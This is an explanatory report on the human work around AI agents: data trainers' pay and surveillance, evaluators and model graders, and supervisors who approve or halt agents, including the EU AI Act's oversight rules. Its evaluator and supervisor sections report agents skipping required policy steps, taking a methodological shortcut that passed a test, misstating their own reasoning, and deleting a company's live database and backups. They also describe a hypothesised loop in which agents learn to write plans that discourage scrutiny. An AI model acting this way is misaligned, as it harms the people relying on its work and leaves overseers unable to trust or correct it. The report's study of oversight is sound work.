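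Scale AI has a much larger pool of workers. More than 900,000 freelancers do tasks on its platform Outlier, and Meta owns 49% of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The figure isn't directly comparable with Mercor's, which counts people paid on a given day. Surge AI competes for the same customers, as does Turing, which started out matching remote programmers with employers.

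Advertised pay varies widely. In early December 2026, AITraining.jobs, which collects listings from these companies, showed 4,968 open roles in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). The typical range was $35 to $150 an hour, with a median of $50. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the site's *AI Training Rate Card* showed $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. The highest rates make headlines, as in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), about listings for civil rights attorneys. Even $400 may be less than a law firm would charge, since *JudgmentBench* valued the time of lawyers at its partner firms at $1,000 an hour.

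Income depends on the number of hours worked as well as the hourly rate. At the median rate of $50 an hour, Mercor's average daily payment would cover less than three hours of work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the union Communications Workers of America, lists waiting for work, unpaid training time and sudden loss of access to work among their problems. These workers are further from the bottom of the market than the outsourced staff who label data for low pay at firms such as Sama. Sama is now liquidating and blames litigation, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*.

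The companies generally hire trainers as independent contractors, and some trainers dispute that status. Workers in California sued Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that they were employees and that misclassification had cost them wages. Monitoring is a newer source of conflict. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. It alleges that up to 19 trackers monitor Outlier's workers and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Scale rejects the allegations and says it discloses its practices and contributors agree to them. Regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026).

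### What trainers think of the work

Trainers have good reasons to take these jobs. The union report, though mostly critical, records that they value flexible and accessible work, and a specialist can earn well above the median from home. Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas who worked through Mercor and Handshake, found the pay appealing at first, but then the hours grew, the deadlines tightened and the supervisors' feedback became demoralising, according to Human Resources Director's account of her interview with the New York Times.

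Carolina Perez Sands, a speech and language pathologist, trained models for Mercor in Portuguese and creative writing. The model learned from her corrections so quickly that they became unnecessary within about a week. She concluded that "my job is actually making this more of a monster" and left for a job in sales.

Her account shows how a trainer can run out of training work. It is harder to tell whether trainers are also replacing themselves in their original professions. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates occupations by how feasible it would be to build practice environments for their tasks, and assumes that even subjective tasks qualify if someone can break them down into verifiable criteria. Rubric writers do this, so the worry has a basis. But a profession involves much more than the tasks agents practise on. In Mercor's survey, lawyers spent half their working time on core legal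 activities, and contracts and legal documents took up about 15% of that half, or roughly 7% of the total. An agent that reviewed contracts perfectly would leave most of a lawyer's week unchanged. That is less reassuring over several years, because Mercor's experts also write tasks for legal research, due diligence and litigation strategy.

### Meta's recording of its staff

Employees hired for other work can also become trainers. In April 2026 Meta told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and take screenshots under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative. The company's models were good at coding but still poor at using things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta argued that agents meant to help people with everyday computer tasks needed "real examples of how people actually use them".

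Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a memo, first reported by The Verge, in which Meta's technology chief Andrew Bosworth described a future where agents do most of the work and employees "direct, review and help them improve". Bosworth also told an employee that nobody could opt out on a work laptop. The same month, Meta announced it would cut about a tenth of its workforce.

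More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition against the programme. Some worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and others that it would help build their replacements. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that in June Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the programme was still suspended two months later, and that Meta would make participation optional if it resumed.

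Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings. Training on them would have taken more human work, because a recording shows what somebody did but not what they were trying to do or whether they did it well. *WorkGenesis* similarly notes that workplace records in general are abundant but rarely organised into tasks an agent can learn from. Meta's employees supplied raw material for demonstrations, but it isn't clear that they taught an agent anything.

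### Teaching at the deployer

A contract-review agent can already read contracts when a company buys it. The company's lawyers still have to write down how the company negotiates, for example what liability cap it prefers and what it will accept under pressure. Much of this may never have been in writing, because experienced colleagues knew it.

Pan and colleagues found that 79% of deployed agents relied on people to write these instructions by hand. A minority of deployers also retrain the model. One team they interviewed retrained an open model for infrastructure maintenance because it had to handle a high volume of work and the company already owned the necessary chips. Most teams preferred instructions, which needed fewer examples and were easier to keep when the model changed.

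Instructions don't always keep working when the model changes, though. Teams adjust their instructions and tests to how one model behaves, and a newer, better model can break an agent that worked. The deployer's trainers may then have to revise and retest their instructions even when the job hasn't changed. Some teams run the old model alongside the new one for this reason.

The documents also need upkeep. If the company raises its minimum liability cap from $2 million to $3 million, somebody has to change the purchasing policy, the negotiation guide and any sample contract that repeats the old figure. Otherwise the agent may find both numbers and use the wrong one. When the agent makes a mistake, a trainer has to work out the cause before fixing it. If the agent read an outdated guide, telling it to be more careful won't help. If it had the right guide but misread the clause, the trainer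 might add a worked example or have a person check that kind of clause from then on.

### When a correction becomes training data

A company lawyer might read an agent's review of a contract, delete a false alarm, add a clause it missed and send the result to the purchasing department. If the software stores the agent's version next to the lawyer's, and the vendor later trains its model on thousands of such pairs, it is unclear whether the lawyer was operating the agent or training it.

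Asking whether the lawyer would have done the same work if the software had stored nothing is a better test than splitting the time evenly between the two categories. The lawyer would have, because the purchasing department needed a correct review, so the time belongs in the budget for running the agent, even if the correction later turns out to be valuable training data. A stored correction doesn't teach the agent anything until somebody uses it to change an instruction, a document or the model's weights.

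Suppose the software also prompts the lawyer to choose a reason for each edit and write a rule for similar cases. If the corrections take twelve minutes and the explanations take another three, the twelve minutes are operation and the three are training, because the review was usable without the explanations. The time an engineer later spends selecting and cleaning the stored pairs is also training. If a company has its lawyers correct trivial wording during a trial period only to produce better examples, all of that work is training, because the lawyers would not otherwise have done it.

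When a lawyer makes a correction, nobody knows whether it will prevent hundreds of future mistakes or none, so that possible benefit is not a good reason to count it as training. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats learning from accumulated feedback as one of several ways to improve an agent, and many stored corrections will presumably never be used. Counting them as training would also make the agent look more autonomous than it is. A manager could move all twelve minutes to the training budget and report that each review needs almost no human time, even though lawyers were still correcting every one.

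Who should pay for the training depends on who benefits from it. If the three minutes of explanation improve only the company's own instructions, the company should budget for them as part of setting up and maintaining the agent. If the vendor uses them to improve a model it sells to all its customers, the company's lawyers are doing unpaid work for the vendor, and the company could reasonably ask for a lower price or refuse to share the data.

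## Output evaluators: people who judge agents' work

Output evaluators judge an agent's work after it is finished, so unlike supervisors, they can't stop a mistake. If an airline's agent cancels a reservation against the fare rules, an evaluator can mark the conversation as wrong. But the agent doesn't change until someone uses that mark to rewrite its instructions or retrain the model.

### Judging results and judging steps

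The most direct check is to compare what the agent achieved with what it should have achieved. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript (the full record of an agent's messages and tool calls) from the outcome (the state of things afterwards). An agent can write "Your flight has been booked" without booking anything, so the evaluator has to check the airline's database for the reservation.

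An agent can reach a correct outcome through a faulty procedure. Suppose it must verify a customer's identity before changing a booking, but skips that step. If the customer is genuine, the database ends up correct, but the next caller may be a stranger with somebody else's booking number. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a correct outcome reached this way "corrupt success". They ran three models on τ-bench, a test in which an agent serves simulated airline and shop customers under a written policy. Between 27% and 78% of the reported successes involved at least one violation. These figures are rough, because a model grader identified the violations and the researchers also found faults in the test itself when they read 131 cases by hand.

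Some rule violations hardly matter. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score broke at least one procedural rule, but one common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced over the path it took, because agents find valid routes the test's designers didn't foresee. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, though an airline might object to that. It seems sensible to judge the result and the few steps that could hurt somebody if skipped, such as identity checks and payment approvals.

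The steps matter more in research, where no database can confirm the result. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific work. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. Without those, an evaluator can't easily tell whether a reported result was typical or the best of many attempts.

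### From a reference set to live checks

The usual process starts with a reference set of questions or tasks for which experts have settled the right answers. Pan and colleagues found that teams working in human resources, infrastructure and data analysis write a first set, collect real conversations once people are using the agent, and have experts add to the set from those conversations. Anthropic suggests beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, and keeping a task only if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on it. The set should also include requests that the agent ought to refuse, because otherwise an agent that approves every refund request would get a perfect score.

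The reference set is then used to test a model grader. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping some expert-marked examples out of the grader's instructions, since a grader that has seen the answers may only be repeating them. A random sample may also contain too few rare errors to test the grader reliably. If 20 of every 1,000 outputs are clearly defective, a random sample of 100 will contain about two, and missing one of them changes the grader's measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Jarmak suggests including more defective outputs, say 40, and correcting for their true frequency when estimating performance on live work.

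Once the agent is live, the grader scores each output and sends low-confidence cases to experts. Pan and colleagues interviewed teams that work this way, including one whose agent helps clinicians get insurance approvals. That team's experts also check a random share of the high-confidence outputs, which is essential because errors the grader missed would not appear among the flagged cases.

### How many outputs people have to read

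Suppose an agent produces 10,000 outputs a week, the grader flags 12%, and experts sample 3% of the rest. They read 1,200 flagged outputs and 264 of the other 8,800, or 1,464 in all. That is far less than reading everything, but when errors are rare, a sample of 264 may contain few or none.

Reviewers need to check about 300 randomly chosen outputs without finding an error before they can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. If 1% of outputs are wrong, the chance that *n* in a row are right is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need about 3,000 reviews without an error. If they find one error, they need about 475 reviews to support the 1% claim.

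The weekly sample of 264 is slightly too small. Even if every output in it is correct, the experts can conclude only that the error rate among unflagged outputs is probably below 1.1%, which could still mean almost 100 wrong outputs a week. The same problem arose in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), where a grader raised no false alarms in 100 fault-free runs, but its true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3.6%, by a slightly more cautious calculation.

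A clean sample is also quite likely when the grader is missing errors. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 outputs are wrong and the grader flags 160 of them, leaving 40 among the 8,800 it passed. A random sample of 264 of those 8,800 would contain none of the 40 about 30% of the time. The experts can combine several weeks of samples for a firmer answer, but only if the agent and its work don't change during that time. The share worth reading depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

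### How common human evaluation is

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how organisations check their agents. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents. They then narrowed the survey to 86 systems in production or pilot use. Respondents could skip any question, so the main percentages rest on very different numbers of answers:

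| Finding | Share | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People check the agent's output | 74% | 31 survey responses |
| A model grader scores the output | 52% | 31 survey responses |
| The team has no formal benchmark | 75% | 20 interviewed teams |
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey responses |
| The team uses a model without retraining it | 70% | 20 interviewed teams |

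The 74% is therefore 23 of 31 respondents. Even with a random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%, and this sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited through a Berkeley conference, an online course, a meetup and their professional networks, and began the interviews with contacts at large technology companies. Some companies' policies also prevented their teams from taking part.

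Respondents could choose several methods, and 39% combined human checks with a model grader. Their answers therefore don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that 74% of the agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". The 74% also includes agents whose proposals a person approves before anything happens, such as those that recommend repairs for engineers to carry out. This report defines those people as supervisors, so the share of systems with evaluators in the narrow sense may be lower.

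The 15 teams without a benchmark relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons of two versions of the agent with live users. They may have had practical reasons for this. Building a proper test set can take months of collecting and labelling data, and one customer's set may be useless for the next. In some work, mistakes also take a long time to appear, and the insurance team learned of them only through financial losses or delayed approvals for patients.

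A slightly later and much larger survey, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, collected 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. In it, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model graders, probably as shares of the organisations that evaluate their agents at all. Among respondents with agents in production, 22.8% did no evaluation. LangChain sells evaluation software and anyone could answer its survey, so this sample has its own biases. The lower figure for human review doesn't establish a decline, since the two surveys asked different people different questions.

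Both surveys are now a year old, and neither measured how many outputs people read, so a team that reads ten a month counts the same as one that reads them all.

### How often experts disagree

An expert's verdict is a good standard only if other experts would reach it too. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two reviewers agree, but this can be misleading when most outputs are fine. In Jarmak's example, two reviewers each pass 90 outputs out of 100, and they agree on 90. If they had handed out the same number of passes at random, they would still have agreed on about 82, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

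κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

For *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), Im and a colleague independently marked 120 conversations from the successor to τ-bench. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.69 on whether the agent had handled the request correctly and 0.48 on whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. Although both had the same policy document, their kappa was only 0.31 on whether the agent had followed it, even after they met to agree on a criterion and marked the conversations again.

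Professionals in other fields agree somewhat more, though far from perfectly. Lawyers and finance experts marking answers for *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) reached an average kappa of 0.59. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test covering 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of work from their own field and agreed with one another 71% of the time. Narrower questions seem to help. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers agreed closely when they marked reasoning one legal issue at a time.

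Im and the colleague disagreed about whether the agent had handled the request correctly in about 16% of conversations. Disagreement on this scale undermines the sampling arithmetic, which assumes that reviewers recognise the errors they see. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 reviews may only have been lenient.

### What model graders miss

Im also tested model graders on 2,160 conversations. The main grader, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each transcript twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's check of the database on only 56.2% of conversations, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 that the check had marked as failures.

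In 11 of the conversations that people marked, the agent had changed the database when the policy required it to refuse. The grader passed all 11, including one that ended politely after a cancellation like the airline example above. A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them. When given the policy document, it caught all 11. But it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered entirely correct, so it would send most of the agent's good work to the experts.

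A simple program did better on these errors. It compared whether the task called for a change to the database with whether one had happened. The program caught all 11 errors and wrongly failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. But it can't tell whether a change was the right one, so it would pass a refund of the wrong amount. Someone also has to specify in advance which requests call for a change. Still, when a program can settle a question, there is little reason to have a person or a model judge it.

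The way people use a grader can also make it unreliable. Mohammadi planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk and showed a grader only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the grader flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty records, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often because it had no way to see those faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it caught all of those faults and raised no false alarms. However, the faults were artificial, and seeing the agent's tool calls was not enough for Im's graders.

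In specialist fields, graders can mistake similar wording for a correct answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found that graders relied on overlap with the reference answer and often missed contextual errors. The graders in the study of legal reasoning accepted concepts that were similar to the right one but legally different. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five graders matched clinicians on only some of eleven criteria, and recommends comparing a grader with physicians on each criterion separately.

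Applying a fixed correction to an AI grader's marks wouldn't solve this. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models the same marking criteria as physicians. On one set of diagnostic cases, Gemini agreed with the physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude 28%. Claude was the harshest of the three on a second set of cases and the most lenient on a third. If a hospital added a few points to correct its grader's marks on one task, the same adjustment could make the marks less accurate on another.

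### The case for model graders

Despite these faults, model graders are cheap enough to run on every output. Im's grader with the policy document cost $5.10 for all 2,160 conversations, or about a quarter of a cent each. Each expert comparison in GDPval took over an hour.

A fair test of an automated grader compares it with human experts, who also make mistakes. In PRBench, the two best graders agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.60 against 0.59). In GDPval, the automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

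In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a panel of model graders matched the original expert panels more closely than a second human panel did, although the second human panel rescored only 30 cases.

These are good reasons to use graders widely, but average agreement can hide a serious blind spot. Im's main grader was extremely consistent but passed nearly every forbidden change. For an airline or a shop, a few expensive mistakes of one kind may matter more than agreement on thousands of routine conversations.

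A modest amount of expert work can improve a grader considerably. Buckley and colleagues trained a small model on two to 46 physician-marked cases per task. On one set of difficult published cases, its agreement with physicians rose from 82% to 92%, the same rate at which physicians agreed with each other. It reached physicians' level of agreement on three of the five tasks. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes another way to improve graders, which is to have them gather their own evidence before giving a verdict. Such a grader could look up the cancelled reservation in the airline's database, but it would still have to interpret the fare rules correctly.

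It is less clear how much human checking must continue after that. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the grading system is robust. Jarmak would repeat the comparison with experts whenever the subject, criteria, output format or model changes. The two approaches may require similar amounts of checking in practice, since developers release new models every few months and companies keep changing their policies.

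People also have to check the tests themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grading program that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

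## Supervisors: people who approve, watch and stop agents

A supervisor oversees an agent while there is still time to prevent its mistakes. In the refund example, the supervisor is the employee who sees "May I refund $400?" and can refuse before any money moves. The job also includes deciding in advance what the agent may do and working out afterwards what it did.

Working out what happened looks a lot like evaluating, and one person may do both from the same log. But an evaluator grades the work, while a supervisor has to decide which payments to reverse, whether the agent can keep running and which of its permissions to remove.

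### Before, during and after a run

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, in a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary lab tasks. They also interviewed people who build and use agents. The laboratory's cases show in detail what supervising agents involves, but one laboratory isn't enough to establish how often agents go wrong.

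Before a run, a supervisor can limit which folders the agent opens and how much computing time it uses, and decide which actions need approval. The supervisor can also tell the agent how to do the task, and the laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much to tell it. A minimal prompt gave the agent a goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal one added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made bits of code. The project's supervisor, Rachel, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into a test. Outside a test, that would be welcome, but someone has to write the prompt, and beyond a certain level of detail it is quicker to do the task by hand.

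The best example of what a monitor could look for during a run is a check used by Ryo, the lead researcher, although Ryo's team examined runs only afterwards. An agent had to label each moment of a fruit fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing". Ryo looked at a simple plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they didn't, something had already gone wrong. The check takes seconds, and someone who knows about flies can do it without reading code. It can still miss errors, because the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame while the plot still looks fine.

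A task on the flies' speed shows the value of reconstructing events afterwards. The agent was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with a light on and off, then average across the group. Instead it used one fly to represent all of them. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. Ryo called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team discovered the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

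Software developers supervise agents under more ordinary working conditions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but they rarely watched the agent while it ran. Most looked at its reasoning only when something prompted them to. The researchers suspect this was because the developers had split the work into small tasks that finished quickly and were easy to check.

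Developers reviewed code more carefully when more depended on it. One who worked on part of a larger system said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. These developers were experienced and worked at well-resourced companies, and agents now take on much longer tasks than in mid-2025, so the habit of skipping live monitoring may be riskier today.

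### Does a human supervisor make an agent safe?

The usual argument that a human supervisor makes an agent safe depends on four premises:

1. The supervisor can see what the agent did or is about to do.
2. The supervisor can tell whether it is wrong.
3. The supervisor has the time and authority to stop it.
4. The supervisor will in fact stop it.

All four conditions have to hold at once. If each held in 90% of the cases where the ones before it held, the supervisor would stop only about 66% of harmful actions.

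Agent developers have put most of their effort into the third premise. Passi and Singh observe that adding a confirmation prompt or a pause button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done. But without that account, supervisors may not know when to pause the agent.

### Seeing what the agent did

Agents usually leave a full record, but often nobody has time to read it. In one experiment that Passi and Singh describe, researchers gave five cooperating agents a quiz question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that would take about half an hour to read.

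Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker but less reliable, because a model's account of its reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent misstated its own reasons around 10% of the time, and did so with such confidence that the developer couldn't tell. Many of the developers treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done. This saved a lot of reading, but an agent can depart from its plan, and the final answer may reveal little about what it did, as in the fly-speed task.

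The premise is much more plausible for small, self-contained actions. A refund card that shows the order, the amount and the customer's history gives an employee most of what they need. Passi and Singh suggest a similar feature for longer work, which would let a user click on part of the output and see the steps behind it.

### Telling whether it was wrong

Even with a clear view, a supervisor has to judge better than the agent in at least some cases, and know which ones. The broadest evidence on this comes from experiments in which people and AI systems did the same task separately and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance using Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of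 individual scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as a supervisor does when approving or refusing. When the AI was the stronger of the two, adding a person made the result worse (*g* = −0.54), and when the person was stronger, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Two tasks from one of the experiments, with the same AI accuracy in each, show the pattern:

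| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, supervision gets harder to justify on accuracy alone as agents improve, because a supervisor who is worse at the task than the agent will often overrule it when it is right.

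Those experiments mostly predate today's language models. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update on generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 comparisons. AI agents did the update's searching, reading and data extraction. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, so the study is also an example of fairly light supervision.

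These results weaken the second premise but don't refute it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, which is quite different from watching an agent carry out a long task. An average also counts all errors equally. Suppose an agent gets 980 of 1,000 refunds right, and one of its 20 errors is a payment of $50,000. A supervisor who catches that payment but wrongly blocks ten good refunds reduces the number of correct decisions to 971, but the shop would still be better off with the supervisor.

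Familiarity with the work matters too, and agents reduce it. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they understood code less well when they hadn't written it, and that they had to review it all again after each fix. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, though tests can miss errors. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought it "looked legit", while admitting, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

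### Having the time and authority to stop it

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Aquino (2026) reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* that this took nine seconds and that the founder, Jeremy Crane, was watching at the computer. Crane had full authority over the agent, but realised something was wrong only when text messages arrived about systems going down. Thirty hours later Crane was still working to restore service.

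Nobody can supervise an agent at that speed just by watching it. An approval step avoids the problem because the agent waits for a person to answer. PocketOS had written safety rules for the agent, but the command that deleted the database required no confirmation.

Employees lack authority over their agents more often than founders do. One developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues used an agent that another team had set up, and had no say over which model it ran on. Stopping an agent can also create a lot of extra work, so an employee with a deadline may well let a doubtful run continue. When an agent the same developer was using went off course, giving it the right information didn't get it back on track, and the developer had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

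Passi and Singh advise organisations to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords or order a rerun, and to count oversight as part of their jobs. When managers add oversight to a full workload, supervisors have no time to use their authority.

### Choosing to stop it

A supervisor who could stop a bad action may still approve it through overreliance, which means accepting a system's output that they would have rejected if they had used their own judgement properly. Mitchell and colleagues list several causes. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong (automation bias), and they are more likely to agree with an answer if they see it before forming their own. Repeated requests also cause approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve.

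How people think of the agent may also affect how carefully they review its work. Aquino cites a study by Boston Consulting Group and a Boston University professor in which managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it. A Wharton School study found that people accepted AI answers with little scrutiny, and felt more confident, even when the answers were wrong.

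Users who approve their own agent's actions also have an incentive to say yes, because every refusal delays the job they want finished. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the approval to someone who doesn't benefit from it and dropping productivity targets that reward volume. Someone working alone with a coding agent can realistically follow only the second recommendation.

A high approval rate, such as the 97% among Claude Code users, can be consistent with careful review, because a careful person would approve 97% of requests if 97% were fine. To check whether a supervisor is being careful, an organisation can plant known errors among the requests and count how many the supervisor catches, which is one of the methods Mitchell and colleagues propose. A precise estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a supervisor catches 12 out of 20, the true detection rate could plausibly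 be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. Supervisors may also resent the test, since the results could be used in their performance reviews.

### Bainbridge's argument about lost skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* argued that automating a process can make the human operator's job harder. Designers automate the parts they understand and leave the operator to do the rest and watch the machine. Operators who rarely do the work themselves lose their skill at it and their sense of what is going on, but they need both when something unusual happens and they have to take over.

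Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that long use of agents weakens the attention, judgement and job knowledge that a supervisor needs. They cite research on lost skills and weaker critical thinking among users of automated systems, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and agents learn to write smooth plans that discourage scrutiny.

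The claim about overreliance has stronger support than the claim about lost skill. Much of the evidence for lost skill comes from people who used AI to write or make decisions, rather than from studies that followed supervisors of agents over several years. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. The developers who learned to split work into small, checkable tasks had already adapted to some extent.

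The most direct remedy is practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly do the underlying work without AI, take breaks and rotate between tasks. They also suggest that supervisors record their own view before seeing the agent's. A shop could have its staff settle one refund in twenty entirely by hand, though a manager who bought the agent to save labour may be reluctant.

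### Fewer approvals, better chosen

Most of these objections apply when a person has to approve or watch every step, which oversight doesn't always require. At PocketOS, a credential that couldn't delete the live database would have prevented the loss with nobody watching. An agent can also finish a batch of related work and submit it for one review, or ask for permission only before actions that are hard to undo.

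In the newer meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found some support for dividing the work like this. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they treat the finding as exploratory. A supervisor who judges only what they know best, such as whether a long-standing customer deserves an exception, has a better chance of improving on the agent's decision.

Software can also choose which actions reach a person. In the coding tool Cursor, a feature called Auto-review uses a small language model to check actions against the user's request before the agent carries them out. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that most actions don't need this check because the user has already allowed them or they run in a sealed-off environment. The model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and sends the agent an explanation. The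 agent can often then find a safer way to continue without asking the user.

About 7% of conversations in this mode include at least one interruption. Gomes and McPeak contrast this with the roughly 40% of actions that were previously blocked for some business customers. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of conversations among all users of the mode and the second is a share of actions at a few companies, but the number of prompts has probably fallen a lot.

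Fewer prompts can make each one more worth reading. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that need a check, and two of them are dangerous. If a person has to approve them all, one prompt in 500 is for a dangerous action. An automated reviewer that blocks 4% would block 40 actions, and if both dangerous ones are among them, one block in 20 is of a dangerous action. But if the reviewer lets a dangerous action through, no person sees it before it happens.

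Cursor tested how often Auto-review misses dangerous actions, but its published figures cover only how often it blocks and interrupts. For the tests, staff used 6,122 labelled actions from the company's own work. They added invented cases, such as an agent touching live data, because the worst actions are too rare in normal use. They also ran cases repeatedly and treated verdicts that kept changing as a sign that their policy was unclear. This moves part of the supervision to the people who write the policy, who can take their time but have to anticipate situations they will never see.

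### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 14*, the provider (roughly, the developer) must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build in the oversight measures, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

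People who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar control. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

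The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months in most cases, and suspend it if there is reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

These rules address the first three premises fairly directly, though they mention "support" but not time. They do much less about the fourth. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but an overseer who understands this bias can still, after hundreds of requests, approve the next one without reading it.

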